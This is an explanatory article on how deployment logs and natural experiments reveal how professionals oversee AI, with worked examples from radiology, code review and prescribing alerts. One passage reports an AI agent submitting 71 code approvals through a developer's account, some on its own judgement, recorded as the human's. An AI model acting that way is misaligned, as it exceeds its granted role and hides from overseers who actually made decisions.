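# Deployment logs as natural experiments on how professionals oversee AI

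## What deployment logs record and what a natural experiment adds

Professionals in many fields now work with AI systems that propose an answer and leave the decision to them. Software flags a scan for a radiologist, a risk score appears beside a call to a child-protection hotline, and an AI agent writes a code change that a developer accepts or rejects. Employers and lawmakers rely on these professionals to catch the system's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Much of the evidence on how well people do this in practice is in records that the systems produce while people use them.

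Oversight here means a professional checking an AI system's output or actions, with the power to reject or change them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as deliberate human activity that reduces a system's risks through monitoring and intervention. This definition includes developers who watch for a slow decline in accuracy and officers who enforce regulations. Under the taxonomy in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, does not count as an overseer, even with the power to intervene. In a log, that person's clicks look the same as those of a careful reviewer who agrees with the system.

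A deployment log is an automatic record of a system in real use. It includes the advice the system displayed, the user's clicks, the time of each event, and the final decision. A natural experiment is a real event that changes people's conditions for reasons unrelated to their own choices, so researchers can estimate its effects. Logs record what people did, but researchers often need an outside event of this kind to learn why they did it.

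In laboratory studies, researchers can control the conditions exactly and plant known errors in the AI's output, but they struggle to reproduce the stakes of real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who for a time saw miscalculated risk scores. They point out that a worker may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of child abuse, and that a randomised trial of showing workers such scores would have been unethical. Experiments also tend to involve little repetition, whereas a log may cover the same people for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated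 exposure to the algorithm.

### One decision, followed through its log

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses an unusually detailed log from an American hospital system to study how radiologists diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs.

When a chest scan enters the queue, the algorithm processes it and outputs either "clot detected" or "no clot detected". A positive result moves the scan to the top of the queue and brings up an orange alert, with a preview of the suspicious slice and a heat map over it. A negative result leaves the scan where it was, with a grey marker. The vendor's software records whether and when the radiologist hovers over the alert or opens it. It also records when the radiologist opens the scan, starts a draft of the report and signs the final version. Hospital records show what happened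 to the patient afterward: deaths, readmissions, orders for blood thinners and further scans.

Even here the entries need interpretation. Radiologists write the diagnosis in prose rather than in a database field, so the researchers extracted it with language-processing software. A hover shows that the pointer rested on the image, but the log gives its duration as one minute across the whole sample, which makes a glance indistinguishable from a careful look. The median time between opening a scan and starting the draft is zero minutes because radiologists often begin dictating at once, so this interval does not measure reading time. For the typical radiologist, the alert arrived after the scan was already open in 99.7% of cases, so opening a scan quickly is not evidence of a response to the alert.

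Other logs lack whole steps. A log may, for example, include only one of two outputs, the one a system should have produced or the one it displayed. In Allegheny County, a software fault made the two differ. Neither output alone would have revealed the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues had both the score that workers saw and the score that the model should have given, so they could study the consequences.

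Logs seldom show what a person read or who made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji was technical lead. Its developers work through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that merge into the program once someone accepts them. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding those by automated accounts, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account, and GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. Saved transcripts of the agent's sessions showed that the agent had submitted these approvals, but not who had made the decisions. Some passed on a decision that Manji had made and others rested on the agent's own assessment, but nobody recorded which were which, so it is unknown how many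 of the 71 lacked a human decision.

Deployment logs can miss a review entirely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review activity on 61.38% of pull requests written by AI agents. But developers can also examine a change in their conversation with the agent, which, as *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out, leaves no trace in the pull request. The share that nobody examined could therefore be much smaller than 61%. A recorded acceptance can also suggest a review that may not have happened. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests and found that the author of the change had also merged it in 95% of them, and that 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge in such data shows that the author was satisfied, but not that a second person checked the change.

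An international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final draft stage in spring 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) connects it with Article 12 of the AI Act, on record-keeping, and notes that it was not yet final in June.

### The arithmetic of the override rate

The override rate is the easiest statistic to get from a log. It is the share of final decisions that differ from what the AI recommended. The rate alone does not show whether professionals are rubber-stamping recommendations, even when it is very low, or being vigilant, even when it is higher. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate need not mean desirable oversight, and calls for reviews of individual cases as well.

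Three quantities lie behind the rate. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the professional rejects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of the correct outputs that the professional rejects. Wrong outputs make up a fraction *e* of the total and the professional rejects a fraction *c* of them, which contributes *e·c*. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − *e* and contribute (1 − *e*)·*f*. Hence:

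override rate = *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

A professional who catches every error and one who misses most of them can both have an override rate of 10%. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the first professional might reject all 50 wrong outputs out of 1,000 and also 50 of the 950 correct ones, a false-override rate of 5.3%. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the second professional rejects a random tenth of its outputs, *e*, *c* and *f* all equal 10%, and the rejected outputs include 10 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Both logs show 100 overrides in 1,000 decisions, but the second professional lets 90 errors through while the first lets none through.

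Even when the error rate is known, the override rate does not determine the catch rate. If *e* is 5% and the override rate is 10%, the catch rate could be anywhere from zero, with *f* at 10.5%, to 100%, with *f* at 5.3%. Because wrong outputs are rare, the override rate depends mostly on how often the professional overrides correct ones.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose that a professional catches 80% of errors and rejects 2% of correct outputs throughout, while a new version of the AI halves its error rate from 10% to 5%. The override rate drops from 9.8% to 5.9%, although the checking is exactly as good as before. (In principle two versions with known error rates give two equations, from which one can recover *c* and *f* if the checking stayed the same.)

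So *c* and *f* need separate estimates, which require knowing which outputs were wrong. A later outcome may show this, but for some decisions the outcome is visible only in cases decided one way. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. Here *c* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The gap between them measures how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, and it is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart, however often they intervene. How readily a person should intervene is a separate question, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports rates for both kinds of mistake from tests in which AI models, rather than people, did the overseeing. When these models also received a detailed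 procedural trace, the share of flawed work they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of sound work they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of flawed and sound items, the trace is worth adding only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide its results into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite information to the contrary. They contrast it with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it err. Wang and Baiocchi model three patterns that can develop with use: growing automation bias; alert fatigue, in which people tire of a system's recommendations and start to ignore them;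 and calibrated reliance, in which people learn when to trust the system. In the formula, growing automation bias lowers both *c* and *f*, whereas growing calibration raises *c* and lowers *f*. Because the override rate depends mostly on *f*, either can make it fall. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's positive findings over time, but could not tell from the log whether this reflected learning or automation bias.

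### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Comparing people who use an AI tool with people who don't can give a misleading picture of how the tool affects their work, because people choose whether to use it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. Before the early adopters used any AI tool, they were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. A comparison made after adoption would have attributed that existing lead to the tools.

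Professionals and sites also differ in the kinds and difficulty of cases they receive. Researchers call this case mix, and it can badly distort a comparison. Hua gives the example of developers who save the strongest model for their hardest tasks. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so the strongest model may look like the least productive one. Differences in who submits the work can also distort a comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares how often people reviewed pull requests with and without traces of AI authorship in the code repositories of AI developers. Pull requests with such traces typically had a lower review rate, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

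Comparing the same people before and after they get a tool controls for differences between people, but not for other things that changed in the meantime. In the hospital data, emergency patients accounted for 56% of scans before the AI arrived and 75% afterwards. At the company that He and colleagues studied, new models came out while management was pressing for more output and AI use was climbing steeply.

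*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and finds that their approval rate rose by 14.5 points as they gained experience. The study goes somewhat beyond a before-and-after comparison. In the same repositories, approvals of code written by people fell and the agents' changes did not get smaller, which makes a general drift towards leniency, or a run of easier changes, less likely. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on individual lines, which fits the paper's interpretation that their scrutiny had become a reflex. But reviewers who had learned which changes were safe would also approve more and comment less, and the log does not show how many errors they let through.

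### Difference-in-differences

In a natural experiment, an outside event, rather than people's own choices, determines who experiences a change. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Its users had to switch to something else, regardless of their skill or plans. Hua compares them with 8,908 developers who used another model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5.

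The usual calculation for such an event is difference-in-differences, which is the change in the affected group minus the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose an insurer gives one office a new version of the AI that assesses its claims, while a second office keeps the old one. The clerks' override rates are as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the new version | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
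| Office with the old version | 11% | 9% | −2 points |

The override rate fell by five points in the first office, which got the new version. It also fell by two points in the office that kept the old one, perhaps because simpler claims came in that season. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of −5 − (−2) = −3 points. The offices can start at different rates because the calculation uses only the changes. The three-point drop in overrides could mean that the AI made fewer errors or that the clerks checked its work less carefully.

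With many people and dates, researchers do the same subtraction by regression. A simple form is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β·Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the result for person *i* on day *t*. The term αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between people, and γₜ absorbs whatever affects everyone on the same day. Dᵢₜ equals 1 when the event applies to that person on that day and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the remaining noise. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences estimate. Hua fits a version of this with separate terms for the weeks before the model's release and for the periods of access before and after the suspension. Staggered adoption, where people start at different dates, requires more elaborate estimators because this regression can use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones.

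The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the event. No data can confirm this directly, because nobody can observe the affected group without the event. He et al. explain which changes the method can handle. If every developer had responded to management's target by splitting work into more pull requests, and counts had risen by 10% across the company, subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove that rise. The subtraction would not remove the difference if adopters' counts had already been rising faster than the other group's, or if the most enthusiastic adopters had changed their working habits in the same month they started using AI. A plot of the months before adoption can reveal the earlier rise, but not a change in habits that began when the developers adopted the tool.

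A placebo test repeats the analysis where no effect should exist, to expose a faulty design. Hua compared the weeks before Fable 5 came out with the weeks of the suspension. Developers lacked the model in both periods, so the estimated difference in the share of pull requests that merged within seven days should have been close to zero. It was −2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is also consistent with a drift of several points between the two groups.

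He and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of three model releases from their release dates. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, a month in which no new model came out. The estimated effect of the fake release was as large as those of the real ones. The estimates evidently reflected the general rise in AI use, so the team drew no conclusion about individual models.

### Five sources of outside variation

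Few organisations set out to run such experiments. The variation comes from schedules, accidents and administrative routine, and its source limits the questions a study can answer.

| Source | What changes | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | A system arrives at different dates in different places or for different people | How do decisions and outcomes change once professionals have AI advice? |
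| Version switch | The model or its settings change while the users and their work stay the same | Do people check differently when the AI gets better or worse? |
| Software fault | Some cases receive wrong output by accident | Do professionals notice errors and reject them? |
| Changed default | The software preselects a different option, or asks for approval at different moments | How much acceptance follows from the path of least effort? |
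| Quasi-random assignment | A rota or queue allocates cases without regard to their difficulty | Do some professionals override better than others on comparable cases? |

Researchers cannot use a rollout to measure a change in overrides, because there was no AI to override beforehand, so they have to compare final decisions or outcomes. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference that assistance makes on first use the immediate effect, and the further difference that long exposure makes the habituation effect. The two add up to the overall effect, so a tool that helps at first and then leads to over-reliance can show an overall benefit near zero. Their skilling effect compares people who lose the tool after long use with people who never had it, and a negative value would mean that skills had decayed. Researchers can measure this effect only when AI is removed. The suspension of June 2026 does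 not qualify, because most of the affected developers carried on with another model.

Researchers come closest to measuring the catch rate when they study faults, because they can work out afterwards which outputs were wrong. The comparison is fair only if the fault affected cases more or less at random. If it mostly affected cases that were easy to judge without the AI, professionals would seem more alert than they are.

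Assignment by rota or queue needs a similar check, because an experienced colleague may quietly take the difficult cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 60 characteristics of patients and their scans, from blood pressure to recent surgery, to test whether patients reach radiologists as if at random. They expect assignment to be closest to random in the emergency department. They collected the data for a causal analysis, still to come, that combines patient assignment with the staggered rollout.

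## Radiologists and a blood-clot detector introduced site by site

The hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied introduced its clot detector at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data run from May 2012 to August 2024 and cover 117,063 chest scans of 84,640 patients, with reports signed by 389 radiologists. Doctors ordered all these scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, so the results do not extend to clots found by chance on other scans.

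| Detector introduced | Sites | Scans, 2012–2024 | Share of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2019 | 3 | 87,580 | 75% |
| July 2020 | 1 | 2,625 | 2% |
| November 2020 | 2 | 16,353 | 14% |
| July 2021 | 1 | 200 | 0.2% |
| July 2022 | 1 | 10,305 | 9% |

The detector is a neural network trained on data that included more than 15,000 expert-annotated scans, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for clinical use. It outputs only yes or no, and a yes (a flag) triggers the orange alert. During the study, the vendor integrated the alerts more closely with the queue and the image viewer.

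The researchers linked the vendor's log to the hospital's records, which hold 16.7 million clinical events of 58 kinds, and to public registries that list each doctor's gender and graduation year. The figures below are for the senior radiologist who signed the final report, though a trainee may have read the scan first. The AI's answer is available for 53,880 of the 62,915 scans after the rollout, so every comparison between the AI and the radiologists leaves out about one in seven scans.

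### Agreement and reliance

The AI and the radiologist gave the same answer on 96.7% of scans.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists confirmed 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results. These averages weight every radiologist equally, including 44 who read just 300 scans between them. Weighting every scan equally gives 83.7% and 98.2%.

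Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude from the gap that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But clots are rare, which alone produces a large gap. A radiologist who ignored the images and diagnosed a clot in a random 10.5% of scans would agree with 89.5% of the AI's negative results and only 10.5% of its flags. The two kinds of disagreement make up almost equal shares of all scans. Radiologists rejected roughly 940 flags and diagnosed roughly 850 clots in scans the AI had marked negative.

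Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for such coincidences. It compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement that two readers would reach by chance, *pₑ*, if each kept their usual rate of positive answers:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

The AI flagged 10.6% of scans and radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.5%. By chance, they would agree on a positive result in 0.106 × 0.105 = 1.1% of cases and on a negative result in 0.894 × 0.895 = 80.0%, so *pₑ* is 0.811. Kappa is then (0.967 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.83. This is high, since 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

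Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it does not separate reliance on the AI from shared competence. Two good readers will both report the same clot, whether or not one has seen the other's answer. Measuring how often radiologists agree with an AI whose output they cannot see would help.

Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, ran a commercial clot detector on 3,316 scans that radiologists at a Dutch academic hospital had already read without such software. The radiologist and the software both found a clot in 633 patients, both found none in 2,588, and disagreed on 95. Agreement was 97.1%, with a kappa of 0.91, slightly higher than in the American hospitals where radiologists could see the alerts. As in the American hospitals, agreement was lower for positive results than for negative ones. The Dutch radiologists'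 readings matched about 91% of the software's flags and 99% of its negative results, although the radiologists had seen no alerts.

The comparison is loose because clots were twice as common among the Dutch patients, and the two hospitals may have used different software (the American paper does not name its vendor). It shows that agreement can reach 97% with no reliance on the software, but not that showing the alerts lowers agreement. Radiologists may even rely too little on such software, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 radiologists.

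The timing data also suggest that some radiologists formed a view before they saw the AI's answer, since the scan was usually open, and dictation often under way, when the alert arrived. They still had time to change their minds, because the median radiologist signed the report about nine minutes after the alert. The log records when the draft began but not its contents when the alert appeared. A copy of the draft saved at that moment would come much closer to measuring reliance, because it would show which radiologists changed their diagnosis afterwards.

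### Why rejections fell

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year the rate had fallen to about 12%, and it then roughly levelled off. They continued to diagnose clots in 2–3% of scans the AI had marked negative.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' later histories that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. The hospital may also have encouraged them to go along with the AI, to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The interface changes may also have contributed, since a better-placed preview makes it easier to see what the software has found. Knowing which flags were wrong would help to separate learning from automation bias, but the log does not record this.

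If radiologists had come to defer to the software in general, they should also have become less willing to diagnose a clot against a negative result, but on average they did not. This is some evidence against general deference, but weaker evidence against deference to alerts in particular, because an orange alert is much more conspicuous than a grey marker. Fatigue might also make people defer, and radiologists did reject fewer flags on night shifts (15.4%) than on day shifts (18.5%), but differences of this size between shifts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Rejections also fell among emergency patients alone, so the growing share of emergency scans is unlikely to explain the fall.

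The overall diagnosis rate suggests that the drop in rejections from 30% to 12% may not simply mean that radiologists began to accept flags they would once have rejected. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans across the whole period, so that change alone would have added about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans (0.18 × 10.7). Yet the share of scans with a diagnosed clot was 10.1% before the rollout and 10.3% after it, and the monthly series has no visible step or slope. The monthly rate swings between 7% and 14%, however, which could hide a rise of two points. The AI may instead have raised fewer false alarms over time, in which case rejections would fall even if the radiologists checked exactly as before. The paper says that the platform's core functionality stayed the same, but it gives the share of flagged scans only for the whole period. Yearly figures would be a simple way to check whether that share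 fell.

The group of radiologists also changed, so the first-year and third-year figures describe partly different people. Of the 187 radiologists who signed reports after the rollout, 80 had signed none before it, and the average radiologist was active in fewer than 24 months. If sceptical radiologists left or moved to other work, the rejection rate would fall without anyone changing their mind. Following the same individuals from year to year would show whether this happened.

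The sites that joined late could also help show why rejections fell. A site that joined in November 2020 should have started with a high rejection rate if experience with the detector brought rejections down, but a low one if the cause was a software update or a policy across the hospital system. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plot the sites separately but do not make this comparison. It would be complicated by the many radiologists who work at more than one site. The eight sites' lists of radiologists add up to 777 names for 388 people, so some of those at a late site had probably used the detector elsewhere.

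### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others accepted nearly all of them. The most sceptical radiologists (the 95th percentile in each year) rejected around 65% of flags at the start, 30% in year two and about 50% by year five. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the later rise among the sceptics may mark a return to independent judgement after a period of too much deference.

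Much of this spread could be due to chance, because a radiologist working at the median pace of 5.4 scans a month sees only about seven flags a year. If every radiologist saw seven flags and had the same 13% chance of rejecting each one, about 38% of them would reject none in a year, and 5% would reject three or more, a rejection rate of at least 43%. The busiest quarter read a median of 982 scans each, enough for about a hundred flags, so comparing only these radiologists would show real differences in judgement much more reliably.

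Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0% (p = 0.037). Neither experience nor the number of scans read was clearly related to rejection. The gender gap may be real, but it is one of several comparisons, and the figures are not adjusted for the cases each radiologist received.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the pointer over a positive alert before signing the report. This hover rate seems at first to measure attention.

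| Group | Average share of alerts hovered over | Flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8.3% | 80.9% |
| Second | 17.8% | 87.7% |
| Third | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Highest | 44.5% | 80.8% |

The paper proposes that radiologists who seldom hover over the alerts bypass them and trust their own reading, while those who hover most are vetting the AI and finding reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but the disagreement could equally come first and lead to the hovering. A radiologist who sees no clot on the scan has a good reason to check what the software flagged, while one who agrees with the alert has less need to. The hover measure also counts someone who studies the scan for ten minutes without touching the alert as unengaged, and counts an accidental pass of the pointer as engagement.

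The average times also overstate how much time the alert typically saved. Radiologists took an average of 30 minutes to finalise a flagged scan when they hovered and 52 minutes when they did not, but the median radiologist saved only 1.4 minutes. A few very long delays, perhaps from interruptions, account for most of the difference in the averages.

### What the rollout can identify

The comparisons so far do not use the staggered rollout, because they all concern scans read after the detector arrived. The rollout can identify the effect of having the AI at all, by testing whether diagnoses, delays or patient outcomes changed more at sites that had just received it than at sites still waiting. It cannot identify an effect on overrides, because there was no AI to override before the detector arrived.

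*Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, a 2026 study protocol, describes a plan to compare the twelve months before a clot detector's introduction with the twelve months after it, and to run the software retrospectively on the earlier scans. This would give the missing baseline, which is how often radiologists agreed with the AI when they could not see its output. If case mix and software stay the same, any rise in agreement above that baseline is an estimate of how far seeing the output changed their decisions. The American hospital system has scans going back to 2012, so researchers could in principle do the same there, site by site.

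Even for diagnoses and outcomes, this rollout is a weaker experiment than one would expect from eight sites. Three of them, with 75% of the scans, started within two weeks of each other, so there was in effect one large event, with a handful of smaller sites as the comparison group. The pandemic followed about half a year later, and scan numbers dropped noticeably. If the pandemic affected the large hospitals differently from the small ones, the parallel-trends assumption fails. Radiologists who moved between sites may have brought habits they developed with the AI to sites that did not yet have it, which would make the effect look smaller. Every site had the detector from July 2022, so the last two years of data have no comparison group.

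By early December 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues appear not to have published their causal analysis. The available results are raw differences between the periods before and after the software was introduced. The mean time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with a diagnosed clot, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours, even though the software was supposed to move their scans to the front of the queue. The paper attributes this to longer review of flagged scans, but the interval also includes the wait for the scanner. Moving scans up the queue probably made little difference, because most alerts reached radiologists who already had the scan open.

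The paper's abstract reports no change in mortality, but its table of patient characteristics shows deaths within 30 days rising from 4.34% to 5.13%. The difference of 0.79 percentage points is more than five times its standard error of 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain it. One-year mortality hardly moved, from 11.7% to 11.8%. The later patients came more often from the emergency department, and many arrived during the pandemic, so the raw figures are not good evidence that the detector did harm and cannot establish that it was harmless.

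Other before-and-after studies of clot detectors have produced conflicting results on speed. In one study covered by Diagnostic Imaging, the wait for positive scans fell from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes with no significant gain in accuracy, but the researchers warned that staffing changes and software updates could have affected the result. Michelle Li of Yale University followed 484 emergency patients with serious clots and found no significant change in reporting time, time to treatment or length of stay, according to AuntMinnie's radiology conference report *ARRS* (2026).

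### Who was right when they disagreed

Later scans may help settle disagreements between radiologists and the AI, but the sample is small. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The paper's percentages correspond to only 48 patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, and 26 whose radiologist had rejected the AI's flag.

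On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 54% of the 48 patients had no clot. In another 31%, the radiologist alone again diagnosed a clot, and in 15% both found one. Among the 26 patients with a rejected flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 17 patients and both found a clot in eight. Only the radiologist found a clot in the remaining patient.

A diagnosis normally leads to treatment with blood thinners, so the clot may have gone by the second scan, and the 54% can't be read as the radiologists' error rate. When the AI and the radiologist had both detected a clot on the first scan, they both detected one again only 36% of the time, which doesn't mean the other 64% had been false alarms. The eight cases in which the radiologist rejected a flag and both later detected a clot are just as ambiguous, because a new clot could have formed between the scans. Patients who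 return within a month are also a small and unusual group.

Expert review of the original scan is a better guide. In the Dutch study, two readers independently re-examined the scans on which the radiologist and the software disagreed, and a third settled any differences between them. They concluded that the radiologists had missed 60 clots that the software had found, and that the software had raised only two false alarms. If those radiologists had seen the software's alerts and still reported the same findings, nearly every override would have been a mistake. However, 46 of the 60 missed clots were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where experts often disagree, and the reviewers could see both the radiologist's report and the software's output.

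A larger review in the United States found the opposite. Researchers at Northwell Health compared a detector with radiologists' reports on 32,501 scans, as Iversen (2026) describes in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*. Expert reviewers agreed with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where the radiologist had rejected a flag, and in 89.8% of those where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged. The same company, Aidoc, made the software in both studies. Radiologists who rejected a flag had nearly always missed a clot in the smaller review, but were usually right at Northwell. The 16% of flags that radiologists rejected in the rollout study could therefore be mostly correct rejections or mostly errors.

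Reviewing only the disagreements also misses errors that the AI and the radiologist share. If both miss a clot, the scan counts as correctly negative. Every known AI error is then one that the radiologist rejected, so the measured catch rate is 100% however poor the checking was. To estimate the rate properly, experts also have to read a sample of the scans on which both agreed.

### Audits of overridden drug alerts

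Hospitals have much longer experience of auditing overrides in electronic prescribing, where the software may warn a doctor about a dose, an allergy or a drug interaction. Most of these systems apply fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor's position is similar to the radiologist's, and researchers have often judged the overrides one by one.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 such studies. Typically, a team of doctors, pharmacists or nurses set criteria based on clinical guidelines and checked each override against the patient's chart. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46–96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29–100% of those overrides appropriate. The appropriate share varied greatly with the type of alert, from 63–100% for allergy warnings to 27–88% for warnings about kidney function.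 In one of the primary-care audits, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers found 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate because the drug combination put the patient at risk or made the treatment less effective.

These audits show what share of the overrides were right, which the radiology log does not. If *e* is the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, that share is *e·c* / (*e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*). It is not the same as the catch rate, and a team that examines only overrides cannot calculate *c* or *f* because it never sees the alerts that doctors accepted.

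In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. They judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor who received it had responded well.

| | Doctor overrode | Doctor accepted | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
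| Alert was appropriate (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Alert was inappropriate (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, but 93% of the alerts were inappropriate. They rejected 340 of the 354 inappropriate alerts, a catch rate of 96%, and 15 of the 28 appropriate ones, a false-override rate of 54%. Someone auditing only the 355 overrides would have found 96% of them justified and missed that the doctors were rejecting about half of the appropriate alerts. The 54% is imprecise because there were only 28 appropriate alerts, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 70%. The study also concentrated on 20 alerts that doctors overrode especially often.

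Expert judgement is itself uncertain. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, agreement between reviewers (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. In Seoul it was only 0.47 on whether an alert was appropriate and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was. The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert are a poor substitute. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that no reason was selected for 37.7% of overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals, and that 68% of the free-text reasons were meaningless characters.

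The record of the override can also be wrong. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* compared the logged history of 65 overridden alerts with a manual chart check, and the two matched for 88%. The Seoul study found a much larger discrepancy. Its log counted an alert as accepted if the doctor dropped the order, but doctors often prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours, and the reviewers counted those cases as overrides. At least 155 of the 182 sampled alerts that the log listed as accepted turned out to be overrides.

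## Endoscopists working without AI after it became routine

The radiology data cannot show how well radiologists would have read scans without the detector once they were used to it. Four endoscopy centres in Poland have records relevant to this question because they used their AI on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used these records in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* to study colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

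The AI analyses the video during the examination and marks suspected growths on the screen. The endoscopist has to judge each mark and also look for growths the AI has not marked. Suppose a group of patients has 100 growths and the AI marks 90 of them. An endoscopist who can find seven of the other ten unaided will miss three, while one who can find only five will miss five. An endoscopist who can no longer find growths unaided cannot notice what the AI misses. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that human control depends on teams recognising when automation misleads them. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI off.

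The main result of Budzyń and colleagues, from examinations with the AI off, is evidence about a skill that oversight requires. They did not measure whether doctors caught the AI's errors, and their data do not show which growths the AI marked or missed.

### Assignment by date

The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel-cancer screening, and introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the AI processor came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors could not save it for difficult cases. The study covers diagnostic patients, who came because of symptoms or for follow-up rather than for screening, and the same schedule applied to them.

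Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from non-AI days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

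| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

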